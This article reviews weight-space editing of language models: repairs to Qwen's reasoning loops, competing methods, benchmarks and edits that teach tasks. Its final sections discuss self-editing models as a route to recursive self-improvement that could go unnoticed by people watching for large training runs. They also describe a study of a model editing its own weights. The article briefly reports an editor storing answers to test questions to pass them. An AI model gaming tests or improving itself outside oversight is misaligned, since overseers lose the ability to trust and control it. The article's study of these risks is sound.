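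Minimising the sum of absolute values tends to leave most entries at exactly zero. In the example with two activations, suppose the push has to be at least 4 in the loop, where h = (2, 1), and at most 0.5 on productive text, where h = (0, 1). Both v = (−2, 0) and v = (−1.75, −0.5) meet these conditions. Their sums are 2 and 2.25, so the first is the better solution, and it leaves the second column unchanged. The solution therefore determines both which columns to edit and how much to change them.

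Barry kept the eight columns with the largest effect in each layer and solved the problem again for only those columns. A common solver took more than 20 minutes per solve, so Barry wrote one that runs on a graphics processor and takes about a minute.

| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
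| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, direction from Qwen's own answers | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

When it uses Astra's direction, the linear program does as well as Astra while changing one-eighth as many weights. Neither is consistently ahead, and the differences of one or two points probably mean little.

For the last row, Barry also replaced Astra's texts with Qwen's own answers, in which a simple repetition detector labelled tokens as looping or productive. The direction is the difference between the average vectors for the two groups. This edit scored about four points lower on each mathematics test than the edit that used Astra's direction, and no lower on instruction following.

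Comparing a minute with eight hours somewhat overstates the linear program's advantage. Barry also had to collect the activations and tune the program's settings on 128 separate problems. More importantly, both versions edit layers 15 and 19, which Astra had picked.

Barry later tried a steering vector and reports that it "does the same job". If so, the repair doesn't need even the linear program, which would be useful mainly for keeping the push small on productive text and storing the repair in the weights.

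### Invented texts or real answers

Barry found only a small loss with real answers, which seems to conflict with the finding by Wang and colleagues that Astra's short invented texts gave a much more effective direction.

Yang and colleagues also tested what they call a textbook edit, which has the same form as Astra's but takes its direction from looping and productive stretches of Qwen's answers. It changes the 64 columns per layer that write most along that direction. After they tried 32 versions on practice problems, the edited model scored only 27.4% on MATH-500 and 45.9% on GSM8K.

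| MATH-500 score | Astra's formula, 64 columns per layer | Linear program, 8 columns per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from Astra's invented texts | 50.9% (Barry), 51.7% (Yang and colleagues) | 51.7% |
| Direction from Qwen's own answers | 27.4% | 47.8% |

How the columns are chosen makes almost no difference with Astra's direction, but with a direction from real answers, the linear program is 20 points better. The likely reason is that Astra's formula uses u twice, as the direction of the push and in u · wⱼ, which sets the strength for each column. A flawed direction therefore also leads to a poor choice of columns. Barry's two conditions contain only v and h, so a flaw in u makes the push less accurate but doesn't affect when it occurs or how strong it is.

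A direction taken from real answers is likely to be flawed, because a loop differs from the reasoning before it in more than repetition. For example, loops come later in the answer and are more common on hard problems. Averaging over many tokens doesn't remove these differences, but Astra's paired texts cancel most of them because both texts in a pair have the same subject.

This explanation would account for all three findings if Wang and colleagues also let the direction determine the strengths when they compared the texts. But Barry and Yang's team labelled loops and tuned their edits separately, so some of the 20-point gap may have other causes. Anyone with Barry's direction could test this by putting the direction into Astra's formula. If the explanation is right, the score should fall to near 27%.

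Even a good direction may not represent what its name suggests. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths, and found pairs of vectors that each steer for one task but steer for an unrelated one when added together. The name "loop direction" describes how Astra made u. It doesn't establish that Qwen represents looping along u, or that six times the strength has six times the effect. Astra was right to test each strength on practice problems instead of relying on the formula.

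### A small edit found by gradient descent

Syed compared Astra's edit with ordinary training of equally few weights, which the MIT group had not done, and the training needed no model other than Qwen. With thinking off, Qwen answered 7,498 training problems four times each. Syed kept 7,111 correct answers and rewrote them as if Qwen had produced them in thinking mode, with the reasoning followed by a proper ending. Syed then summed the absolute gradient |∂L/∂w| for each weight over 64 batches of these answers and trained only the weights with the largest totals.

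Training 1,398 weights took about seven minutes on one graphics processor. With answers limited to 4,096 tokens, the MATH-500 score rose from 15.4% to 42.9%. Training 140 weights gave 39.0%, and 50 examples were enough to reach about 40%.

Syed also trained randomly chosen weights. Training 1,398 of them gave a score of only 16.3%. Training 139,750, about as many as Astra edited, gave 43.4%, nearly as good as training the same number chosen by their slopes. "Only 0.016% of the weights" therefore sounds more precise than it is, because for this fault a random selection of that size is enough if gradient descent sets the values.

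Syed's edit is also a steering vector. Of the 1,398 weights it changes, 64% are in four columns in the first three layers. The activations that control these columns hardly vary. One averages −2.69 with a standard deviation of 0.07. Qwen's layers have no added constants, so changing a column with a nearly constant activation is the most efficient way to add the same vector at every token. Syed tested this by training only the four columns, then replacing the trained changes with three fixed vectors added to the unedited model. On 96 problems, the fixed vectors scored 45.8% and the trained columns 42.7%, compared with 11.5% for the unedited model.

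Syed then ran both edits under the MIT settings, counting only finished answers.

| Edit | MATH-500 | Answers that hit the token limit | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's | 52.1% | 32.0% | 21,966 |
| Gradient-trained, 1,398 weights | 45.7% | 11.5% | 6,861 |
| Gradient-trained, 139,750 weights, half strength | 46.7% | 42.9% | 16,230 |
| Astra's plus the half-strength edit | 62.2% | 8.2% | 11,523 |

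Astra's edit scores about six points higher than the gradient-trained edit when Qwen can use up to 32,768 tokens. The gradient-trained edit scores higher at every limit up to 16,000 tokens, with 39.5% against 6.7% at 4,096. The gradient-trained edit makes Qwen finish early, often too early, since only 52.2% of its finished answers are correct. With Astra's edit, Qwen thinks for longer, and its finished answers are more often correct.

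The combination scored ten points more than Astra's edit alone and used about half as many tokens. Adding the gradient-trained edit at quarter strength still gave 59.8%, so the gain does not depend on one exact strength. The gain also shows that Astra's edit differs from the one gradient descent found. The two point in almost unrelated directions, and each fixes something the other does not.

The MIT rules would have excluded Syed's method because it uses gradients. The rules also prohibited making Qwen end its thinking early regardless of the problem. The method's nearly constant push comes close to that, although Syed found that the edit does not simply make the end-of-thinking token more likely everywhere. The method also needs correct answers to learn from, which Qwen could supply because it already worked reasonably well with thinking off. The repair carried over to word problems but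 not to programming, where the score on the HumanEval test fell from 27.4% to 23.8%, which could be due to chance.

Syed's result makes it hard to believe that Astra found the place where Qwen's weights are faulty. Syed's edit is in layers 0 to 2, Astra's is in layers 15 and 19, and the Shanghai edits are in layer 23. Loops can apparently be interrupted in many places, which made Astra's search easier than looking for a few wrong numbers among 800 million.

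### Edits by formula

Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, asks how much of this work is planning and how much is linear algebra. Yao's framework runs the target network on up to 64 examples, measures its activations, and calculates new weights with one of four formulas. The first clips abnormally large weights, the second removes or adds a direction, the third rescales activations that have drifted, and the fourth fits a layer to the outputs it should have produced. The framework uses no gradients, and no language model writes any code.

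To control the length of reasoning, for instance, it compares the vectors where a model stops thinking with those where it continues. If Δμ is the difference between the two averages, the basic direction is

d = A⁻¹Δμ

where A measures how much the vectors vary within each group. Multiplying by A⁻¹ reduces the parts of the difference that vary a lot anyway, such as those related to the subject of the text. This is another way to get a cleaner direction from real answers, without Astra's matched pairs. The framework can also remove any part of d that would affect ordinary text. It then adds a multiple of d to the output weights for the end-of-thinking token, so that the token becomes more likely when the model's vector resembles one at a natural stopping point.

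Yao tested the framework on two weight-editing benchmarks that appeared in November. On OpenWSP's public editing tasks, the framework scored 81.07, against 75.73 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, although Sol did better in one group of tasks. On WeightBench's TR02-LOOP task, it scored 0.373, against 0.284 for Claude Opus 5.5.

In another test, Yao gave the framework to two language models as a tool. Over 15 tasks, Kimi K3.1 scored 10.33 when it wrote its own editing code, 29.88 with standard linear-algebra tools, and 65.66 with Yao's framework. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.37, 0.74, and 39.56 under the same conditions. Even with the framework, both models scored below the 81.07 that the framework scored alone. The calculation was the weak point for these two models, and good formulas helped far more than general tools did. The result may not apply to Astra, which managed its own calculations well.

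These results apply to faults that show up in the activations or in pairs of contrasting examples. Someone has to supply the examples and recognise which kind of repair the task needs, and Yao had already built formulas for the common kinds. Yao still assigns the planning to a language model for other work, such as writing controllers for physical tasks, constructing circuits, and adding a skill without examples. Much of what the MIT group asked Astra to do with small networks is in this category, such as working out from the rules of Breakout that the paddle should go where the ball will land, which a linear program cannot do.

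### Which of Astra's steps simpler methods replace

On Qwen, choosing the columns and strengths is the clearest case of a step that needs no language model once the direction and the layers are known. Astra spent most of its working time on this step, and Barry's linear program does it just as well with fewer changes.

The direction is almost as easy to replace. If a good method chooses the columns, replacing it lowers the mathematics score by about four points. With Astra's simpler formula, the texts Astra invented made a much larger difference, so writing them was probably its most useful decision. It is less clear whether Astra's choice of layers can be replaced. Barry reused Astra's layers, while Syed's ranking found other layers automatically but required gradients.

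All of these methods still require a diagnosis. Barry's repetition detector is useful only to someone who already suspects repetition. Syed didn't have to label any loops, but chose training answers from the one mode in which Qwen rarely loops. Astra's prompt had already mentioned looping, though, so the diagnosis was one of the easier parts of the job for a person or a model.

Barry and Syed also already had Astra's finished edit when they started. Their methods show that the repair takes little computation once somebody has decided what to calculate. Astra made that decision itself, and an engineer using the simpler tools would still have to make it.

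## Does it work with other editors, models and tasks?

Kundu repeated all eight MIT experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 in Astra's place and added two more. Kundu wrote the grading rules for each experiment before Claude's first attempt, allowed three to five attempts on most networks, and spent $83.38 on calls to Claude. Most of the targets were new networks that Kundu trained, so most of the scores aren't comparable with the MIT group's. The Qwen experiment is the exception, because it used the same Qwen model, tests and sampling settings.

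### Claude's repair of Qwen

Claude reached the same diagnosis as Astra, although the MIT group's prompt had mentioned looping and Kundu's did not. In the first practice batch of each run, 87% to 94% of Qwen's answers hit the token limit, and nearly all of those kept repeating "Wait". The diagnosis was still fairly easy, because the practice tool reported how many answers hit the limit and how often they repeated themselves.

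The repair was quite different. Just before Qwen chooses a token, it rescales its final vector with a set of stored gains, then compares the result with a table of token vectors to give every token a score z. Claude multiplied all the gains by 0.6 or 0.68, which multiplies every score by the same number. Sampling divides the scores by the temperature, so with a factor of 0.6 and a temperature of 0.6,

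0.6z / 0.6 = z / 1.0

and the edited model samples as if the temperature were 1.0. Claude also scaled down the table rows for "Wait" and scaled up the row for the token that ends the thinking. In the run with 10 forward passes, a bug in Kundu's software stopped Claude from saving the table, so it got much the same effect by changing large matrices in layers 20 to 23.

| Version of Qwen | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | MATH-500 answers that hit the limit | MATH-500 answers stuck in a loop | Weights changed |
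|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 6.7% | 11.6% | 22.2% | 93.3% | 89.7% | 0 |
| Claude's edit, 10 passes | 51.4% | 67.4% | 48.9% | 39.1% | 4.3% | 18.5 million |
| Claude's edit, 25 passes | 55.2% | 64.8% | 43.6% | 28.8% | 1.4% | 8,192 |
| Claude's edit, 50 passes | 58.1% | 68.2% | 54.2% | 32.7% | 7.1% | 6,144 |
| Gains × 0.6 and nothing else | 22.1% | 42.7% | 45.8% | 76.9% | 27.7% | 1,024 |

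The last row shows that stopping the loops is only part of the repair. The higher temperature breaks up most of the exact repetition, but Qwen still rambles until it runs out of tokens. The changes to "Wait" and the end-of-thinking token added another 29 to 37 points on MATH-500.

Claude's best score is ten points above the MIT group's 48.1%, but this doesn't show that Claude is the better editor. Kundu counted only finished answers, and by that rule Syed measured 52.1% for Astra's edit, so the gap is probably nearer six points. Claude also changed the gains, which the MIT rules would not have allowed.

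The two editors found the same fault by looking at Qwen's answers, and each then applied a remedy it already knew. Claude considered subtracting an internal direction, as Astra had, but rejected the idea because the difference between looping and finished answers "mixes loop state with ordinary reasoning and problem difficulty". The diagnosis is therefore reproducible, but the choice of weights depends on the editor, which is further evidence that neither model located a particular set of faulty weights.

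Claude beat Astra's 50-pass score with 10 passes, which makes it more likely that Astra's weak results with smaller budgets were bad luck.

### Where Claude and Astra disagreed

Claude identified the sycophantic Gemma model from its weights in all six attempts, while Astra had failed at the same task in all four of its attempts. Claude had the models' vocabulary and token table, so it could calculate how strongly each attention head copies an answer label such as "A" or "B". Kundu had trained the sycophantic models to repeat whichever label the user suggested, which made the trait unusually easy to detect. The six attempts also covered only three pairs of models, too few to rule out lucky guesses.

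Claude did worse than Astra on the three small text models. When asked what each model was trained on, it answered "English" in all 15 attempts, including those on the models trained on Python and on romanised Japanese. Its list included the main copying head in every attempt. Kundu concludes that Claude is good at finding structures it can recognise or calculate, but falls back on the most familiar answer when asked about a network's training data.

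The game-playing networks that Claude wrote improved a good deal when it could test them. Its usual attempt at Acrobot, which involves swinging up a jointed arm, scored −283 without testing, far below the −91 of a briefly trained PPO network. After five batches of trial episodes, Claude's network scored −85. But on the Atari version of Breakout, with the same budget, Claude found a sign error in its last batch and saved a correction that it could no longer test. The corrected network never served the ball and scored zero in all 100 games.

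### Forty-two tasks under strict limits

In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) compared five models as editors on 42 tasks, with targets ranging from control networks of 2,000 weights to language models of 7 billion. They scrambled the order of the units in the targets so that an editor couldn't rely on remembering where something is in a public model. Software recorded the editors' calculations and flagged any attempt to train the target or run it without permission.

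Each task has a score between 0 and 1:

S = G · e^(−2.23D) · (1 − 0.1u) · (1 − 0.1c)

For a repair, G is the share of the possible improvement that the editor achieved. D is the drop on unrelated tests, u is the share of the allowed edit size that the editor used, and c is the share of the allowed computation. Suppose an edit achieves half of the possible improvement, lowers the score on an unrelated test by 10 points, and uses half of both allowances. It scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.36. Damage to other abilities therefore lowers the score much more than the size of the edit does.

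| Track | Tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 10 | 0.744 | 0.928 | 0.470 |
| Repairing | 13 | 0.404 | 0.571 (9 tasks) | 0.187 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 5 | 0.492 | 0.260 | 0.181 |
| Writing from zeros | 6 | 0.829 | 0.863 | 0.000 |
| Compressing without data | 8 | 0.207 | 0.220 | 0.238 |
| Average of the tracks, all 42 tasks | 42 | 0.535 | Not run | 0.215 |
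| Average of the tracks, 38 shared tasks | 38 | 0.546 | 0.568 | 0.232 |

Sol's lead over Opus on the shared tasks is too small to mean much. Sol had one attempt at each task. Flagged runs also score zero until a person reviews them, and nobody had reviewed the seven flagged runs among Sol's 38 or the 11 among Opus's 77.

The differences between tracks are much larger. Opus and Sol can read small networks and write working control policies without running them. The impossible-edits track requires the editor to refuse when the target lacks the necessary knowledge, but go ahead when the task is only hard. The three Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500 on each of these tasks, about chance, and Sol did worse. An editor with this weakness could easily keep searching for a repair that doesn't exist.

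Marasini and colleagues also conclude that current agents cannot yet patch language models. On four tasks about reasoning loops, Opus scored above zero on three, Sonnet 5.5 on one, and the other models they tried on none. This seems to conflict with Kundu's result, in which Opus raised Qwen's score more than sevenfold. The results probably differ because WeightBench limits how much trial and error an editor can use, and both Astra and Claude made their repairs that way. For half of the 42 tasks, even the benchmark's reference solution uses something the editor doesn't have, such as gradients. A low score on those tasks may only mean that nobody can find the repair from the weights.

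### Small networks with many kinds of task

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, at Stanford, kept their trained target networks below about 400,000 weights so that size couldn't explain a failure. Their benchmark has 210 tasks, including merging two networks, shrinking a network, and finding planted damage. Astra could run a target up to 50 times but could not train it or fit it to data.

Astra solved 1,218 of 1,461 problems, or 83%. The researchers left out another 149 failures because nobody had shown that those problems could be solved under the rules. Counting them would lower the figure to 76%.

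The best predictor of success was whether the weights alone determined the right answer. When they did, Astra solved all 448 problems. In one group of 20, each target contained six counters, and Astra had to say after how many steps the target's output would repeat. If one counter repeats every 4 steps and another every 9, they return to the start together after 36 steps. With six counters, the answer could exceed 10 trillion steps, while a permitted run showed only 1,024. Astra solved all 20 without running a network, by reading the periods from the weights and combining them using a standard theorem about remainders.

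Astra solved 514 of 742 problems (69%) when the answer depended on photographs or other real data it couldn't see. In one task, it had to merge pairs of similar breeds into single classes in a classifier of 20 dog and cat breeds, whose last layer has a row of weights for each breed. Astra averaged, or nearly averaged, each pair's two rows in all ten networks without testing any of them, and failed every time.

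Averaging fails because a photograph shows only one of the two breeds. If a photo scores 10 on the right row and 2 on the other, the averaged row gives it 6, and an unrelated class that scores 8 ranks higher. Taking the larger weight at each position gives a score of at least 10, provided the features entering the layer are never negative. Once Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani mentioned in the prompt that the features are never negative, Astra found this rule itself and solved eight of the ten.

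So Astra knew enough to solve the task but didn't check its assumption. Among all the problems that depended on unseen data, it failed 41% of the ones where it never ran the network and 20% of the ones where it did. The two sets of problems differed, so this doesn't prove that running the network would have halved the failures.

The limit may also change quickly. The researchers gave eight models 30 problems from tasks on which Astra had done badly. Astra had solved 43% of them, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 97%. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 76%, Gemini 4 Neon 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 57%, while none of the three open-weight models solved more than 20%. Choosing tasks on which Astra had done badly exaggerates the improvement, since some of its failures were probably bad luck. Even allowing for that, the improvement was large on the 15 problems that depended on unseen photographs, of which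 Astra solved one and GPT-6.2 Astra solved 14.

### Teaching a task from sixteen examples

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) reports the strongest positive result on language models. A language model can often pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Skianis and Likas gave an editor sixteen examples of a task and asked it to change the target model's weights so that the target would do the task without examples in its prompt.

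The main target model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the six tasks included giving antonyms, naming capitals and adding 7 to a number. Without examples in the prompt, the model scored between 0% and 3%, usually because it copied the input. With sixteen examples, it scored 89.3%.

They compared the edits with ordinary training on the same examples, including LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves a table of weights W fixed and uses gradient descent to train a small correction:

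W + BA

B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If W has 896 rows and 896 columns, it holds 802,816 weights. If B has 4 columns and A has 4 rows, together they hold 7,168. In a rank-1 update, B has one column and A has one row. Skianis and Likas applied a rank-1 update to a single table.

| Method | Finished runs | Average, finished runs | Average, all runs | Average when limited to the 16 examples |
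|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 18 of 18 | 92.6% | 92.6% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 16 of 18 | 93.0% | 87.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 of 18 | 90.4% | 80.5% | Not tested |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16 of 18 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 79.5% (one set of examples) |
| LoRA | All | 87.9% | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| Rank-1 update | All | 88.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% |

Most of the unfinished runs had run out of turns. Excluding them makes Opus in particular look better, since it is slightly above the trained models when only finished runs are counted but well below them when all runs are.

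Any frontier model can also list more antonyms or capitals than it is given, and many of the editors added extra pairs to their code. In some runs these covered up to 98% of the hidden test inputs. When Skianis and Likas gave LoRA the same extra pairs, its average rose to 90.7%. When they limited the editors to the sixteen examples, only Gemini stayed close to the trained models. So the edits are about as accurate as training, but part of that accuracy comes from facts the editors added.

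This knowledge is useful to someone with no labelled data. Gemini received a description of each task and sixteen inputs without answers, and wrote the answers itself. Its 14 finished runs averaged 94%, or 83% with the four unfinished runs included.

### How the edits work, and when they break

Most editors measured how the sixteen examples shift the target's internal vector at the end of the prompt, then stored that shift in the weights. In the neatest version, they took over a single unit in an MLP. Its incoming weights form a detector k for the prompt format, and its outgoing column holds the shift v. For an internal vector x, the unit adds approximately

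(k · x)² v

The detector gives about 1 at the end of a prompt in the right format, so the unit adds the whole shift, v. If the detector gives 0.1 on other text, the unit adds only a hundredth of v. The target therefore behaves almost normally on other text.

This also makes the edits fragile. When Skianis and Likas reworded the prompt as a question and answer, Fable's edits scored 13%, compared with 48% for the rank-1 update and 89% for examples in the prompt. When they told Astra that it would be scored on four wordings, its average over the four rose from 32% to 78%, but its edits became much larger and its score on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%.

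The researchers conclude that weight-space programming "adds legibility, not accuracy". For 47 readable edits, they applied only the part they could interpret, and in 37 cases it kept at least 90% of the accuracy. LoRA doesn't provide a similarly short description of what it changed. The editors didn't discover the method, though. Most of them used the published name for these shifts, "task vector" or "function vector", without prompting.

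The comparison looks better for the edits on Qwen2.5-7B, where Gemini was the editor.

| Task on Qwen2.5-7B | Examples in the prompt | Gemini's edit | LoRA | Rank-1 update | Weights Gemini changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 99.8% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 95.3% | 43,000 |
| Roman numerals | 98.9% | 100.0% | 98.7% | 86.4% | 359.7 million |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 96.0% | 93.1% | 89.7% | 93.1% | 29,000 |
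| Length of a word | 85.7% | 100.0% | 52.8% | 85.2% | 7.06 billion |
| Last letter of a word | 68.5% | 99.3% | 77.5% | 84.5% | 2.74 billion |
| Pig Latin | 43.7% | 51.4% | 25.4% | 29.6% | 6.2 million |
| Average of these six | 82.1% | 89.7% | 73.0% | 79.0% | |

Gemini ran out of turns on a seventh task, writing phrases in camelCase. Its unfinished edit scored 90.9%, while both training methods scored 100%. Gemini still leads LoRA by 12.9 points with this task included, compared with 16.7 points without it. Most of the lead comes from the three tasks about spelling. For word length and last letter, Gemini used the spelling of every token in the vocabulary to calculate the right answer and wrote the rule into the model. LoRA could not have learned that information from sixteen examples, because they don't contain it.

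These two edits are very unlike the small, readable repairs that made the method famous, since the larger one changed most of the model. The same approach was also unreliable on a 14-billion-weight model, where Gemini's word-length edit scored 16.2% and its unfinished last-letter edit scored 99.3% but ruined the model's predictions of ordinary text. Across all the models tested, none of the 44 edits that changed fewer than 100,000 weights raised perplexity by more than 5%, while five of the 14 that changed over 10 million did.

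### Other subjects and a larger Qwen

Hu's team in Shanghai, whose three mathematics searches gained between 5 and 29 points, also had Astra edit Qwen3.5 for six other tests. They used the 0.8-billion-weight model and a 9-billion-weight one, with the same settings and budget as in the mathematics searches. Astra could also choose to keep the original weights.

| Test | 0.8B, before and after | 9B, before and after |
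|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8.4% → 37.8% | 97.7% → 97.4% (discarded) |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 21.4% → 58.1% | 89.3% → 91.1% |
| University science problems (SciBench) | 1.4% → 18.5% | 72.5% → 75.5% |
| Multiple-choice science (GPQA Diamond) | 25.3% → 29.7% | 80.1% → 81.1% (discarded) |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 34.2% → 35.1% (discarded) | 82.9% → 82.2% (discarded) |
| Medicine (MedXpertQA) | 10.6% → 10.8% (discarded) | 34.6% → 33.5% (discarded) |
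| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 0% → 0% | 1.5% → 3.1% |

The large gains are all on the small model, and they probably come from the same repair. When Hu and colleagues tested the mathematics edit on SciBench, the model scored 21.5%, higher than with the edit Astra had made for SciBench. If each edit had improved knowledge of the subject it was made for, the SciBench edit should have produced the higher score.

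The larger model had much less room to improve, as it already answered nearly all of MATH-500 correctly. Its clearest improvement was on instruction following, and this also seems to come from completing answers that were previously cut off. Over 1,920 practice answers, the edit reduced the number that ran out of tokens from 58 to 2, and the number of correct answers rose by 32. On SciCode, the edited model solved one more of the 65 test problems.

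Astra's judgement was reasonably good here. It discarded six edits that had looked promising in practice, and none of them changed the final test score by more than about a point.

### Reading documents and pictures

Hennara and colleagues, at the Saudi company Misraj AI, chose a model without one dominant fault, Qwen3.5-0.8B. It accepts images as well as text, so they asked Claude Opus 5.5 to improve it on handwriting, scanned pages, tables and visual mathematics. They set six tasks with two budgets each, and kept the test data on a separate computer that Claude couldn't reach.

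Claude did best on scanned English pages. The character error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra characters as a share of the correct text, fell 46%, from 0.67 to 0.36. Qwen had often begun its answer as a web page when the correct text was plain, and it read the scans much better once an edit made it answer in plain text.

On English handwriting, the word error rate fell by 43%, but the character error rate hardly improved. The reference texts put a space before each punctuation mark, so "record," counts as an error where the reference has "record ,". Claude's edit made Qwen add these spaces. On practice data, a simple search-and-replace rule did this better than the edit.

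Arabic handwriting was a better test of reading. The error rate fell from 0.82 to 0.66 with the smaller budget but rose to 0.90 with the larger one. Claude calculated that even a perfect boost to Qwen's preferred token would raise the average probability of the correct token only from 0.269 to 0.30. None of the final edits kept any changes to the parts of the model that process images. The researchers conclude that the edits changed how Qwen writes but barely affected its ability to read.

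The mathematics edits hurt performance. The researchers had limited answers to 256 tokens, and about two-thirds of the practice answers hit that limit, so Claude edited the model to give shorter answers. Its larger-budget edit gained 4.3 points on practice problems it had not used for development, but accuracy on a different private test fell from 24.8% to 17.1%. With an edit made for Arabic handwriting, the model scored 27.6% on the same test, so editing itself wasn't the problem.

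This seems to contradict the MIT result, where finishing more answers raised the score. The results probably differ because Qwen's loops were wasted text, so cutting them short lost nothing useful, whereas the unfinished answers in this experiment still contained useful reasoning. Hennara and colleagues recommend that a person approve the diagnosis before an editor acts on it, though they did not test this.

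### Has any edit added an ability?

Most of the later results fit the MIT authors' view that an edit can remove an obstacle but cannot add an ability. The model with the Shanghai mathematics edit solved none of 64 problems from the AIME, a harder competition, the same result as the original model. The small Qwen also still scored zero on scientific programming, and no edit enabled it to read Arabic handwriting properly.

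The spelling and arithmetic edits are the best evidence against such a general rule. With examples in its prompt, Qwen2.5-7B named the last letter of a word 68.5% of the time, and after Gemini's edit it did so 99.3% of the time. On Llama-3.2-1B, Gemini's edits for doubling a number and adding 7 both reached 100% accuracy, while examples in the prompt gave between 80% and 84%. These edits also shifted the model's internal vectors in a direction almost unrelated to the shift that examples cause, so the edited model was probably following a procedure that Gemini had written rather than using its own more effectively.

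Even these target models could already do most of the task before they were edited, and Skianis and Likas warn that their findings don't extend to tasks a model can't do from examples. Editing could also severely damage a model. In one run without labelled answers, Gemini wrote a circuit into Qwen2.5-0.5B that added 7 correctly to every unseen number, but the edit raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 17 to more than 750,000.

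Gemini could write these edits because it could state the rule exactly, as Astra could for Breakout. When a task had no such rule and Gemini could see the test questions without their answers, it stored its own answers one by one. The edited model got every stored item right, but got at most 17% of new antonyms, capitals and translations right.

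## Can models improve themselves this way?

In the MIT experiments, a strong model edited much weaker ones. Franzen noted on the first day that capable models might use the same approach on other models, "or eventually themselves". That would be a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each gain helps produce the next. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in the 1960s. Soon after the MIT experiments, several groups tested whether weight editing brings recursive self-improvement closer.

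### Why weight editing worries people

Maxime Fournes, the head of Pause AI, warned about weight editing on the day of the MIT post. His organization wants frontier development to stop until developers have proved it safe and it is under democratic control. A faster way to improve models would leave less time to prove safety and establish that control.

Leiphone's *0.016% 的 Astra 微创手术，治好了 Qwen 的 3 万 Token 死循环*, a 4 November article on a Chinese technology site, explains why weight editing in particular might have this effect. Once a model can both read and rewrite weights, "AI improving AI" has a shortcut around gradient descent, and it becomes harder to distinguish maintaining a model from making it more powerful. Astra's edit to Qwen is a fair example because it both repaired a fault and multiplied a mathematics score by six.

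The shortcut could also require few resources and be hard to notice. Training a frontier model takes a large cluster of chips and a specialist team, so outsiders have some chance of learning of it. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) ran editing sessions that took a few hours on a single graphics processor. The edited model did only forward passes, the operation a model performs whenever it answers a user, and somebody watching for large training runs would miss a session like this.

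Similar worries about AI research in general predate the MIT post. In January, Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) covered a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that AI systems can speed up progress while making risks harder to detect and control.

Goedecke, by contrast, expects language models to speed up AI research by improving training, not by editing weights directly. If he is right, self-editing should bring small gains that soon run out. Fournes's concern would be much more pressing if the gains were large, or if each one made the next easier to find.

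### A model with access to its own weights

Fan and colleagues worked with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model more than 30 times the size of the one Astra edited. In a commentary also called *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) wrote that their paper "could be cited in the future as a major turning point".

At the start of a session, the model receives its own graded answers to 256 practice problems, with a summary of how many ran out of tokens, how many of those were repeating themselves, and how often the finished ones were right. The summary provides much of the diagnosis. The model can then read and replace its weights in Python, with gradients switched off, and it has 20 forward passes for answering practice problems or recording its internal vectors. One of the helper functions provided removes a direction from a matrix, which is the basic operation in Astra's edit.

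The rules exclude the easy fixes, much as the MIT group's did. The model may not change its token table, output layer or final normalisation. It also may not multiply a whole table of weights by one number, or make itself stop thinking early regardless of the problem. During a session, the model's edits apply only to the copy it tests, and the editing model itself stays unchanged.

To judge an edit, the model uses a paired test, in which the edited and unedited copies answer the same problems with the same random seeds. For problem i, dᵢ is the edited copy's share of right answers minus the unedited copy's. Over m problems, the estimated gain and its standard error are

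δ = (1/m) · Σ dᵢ

SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − δ)² / (m(m − 1)) )

If the unedited copy gets four of eight answers to a problem right and the edited copy gets five, d is 0.125 for that problem. Using the same problems for both copies removes the variation caused by some problems being harder than others. Some random variation remains, because two runs with identical weights and seeds can still give different answers.

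In the main experiment, the software also tested each finished edit on 256 problems that the model couldn't see. The model then decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit. Fan and colleagues ran eight of these sessions and scored the submitted edits on 490 new problems, with eight answers per problem.

| Session | Edit | Gain in the final check, in points | Decision | Gain on 490 new problems, in points |
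|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faster forgetting in 7 layers | 2.5 | Submitted | 0.5 |
| 2 | A direction reversed in the last layer | 6.6 | Submitted | 4.0 |
| 3 | None kept | | Withdrew | |
| 4 | None kept | | Withdrew | |
| 5 | Faster forgetting in 1 layer | 0.2 | Withdrew | |
| 6 | Slower forgetting in 9 layers | 0.2 | Withdrew | |
| 7 | None kept | | Withdrew | |
| 8 | Slightly faster forgetting in 48 layers | 2.5 | Submitted | 6.6 |

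The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are very unlikely to be due to chance. Session 8's edit corrected 439 wrong answers and made 182 right answers wrong. The true gain in session 1 could easily be zero.

The model deserves credit for the five withdrawals. In three sessions every edit it tried failed its own tests, and in the other two it gave up an edit after the final check showed almost no benefit. Sessions 1 and 8 had the same result on that check but very different results on new problems, so the check was only a rough guide. If a withdrawal counts as zero, the average gain was 1.4 points per session, and the 6.6-point gain was the best of eight attempts.

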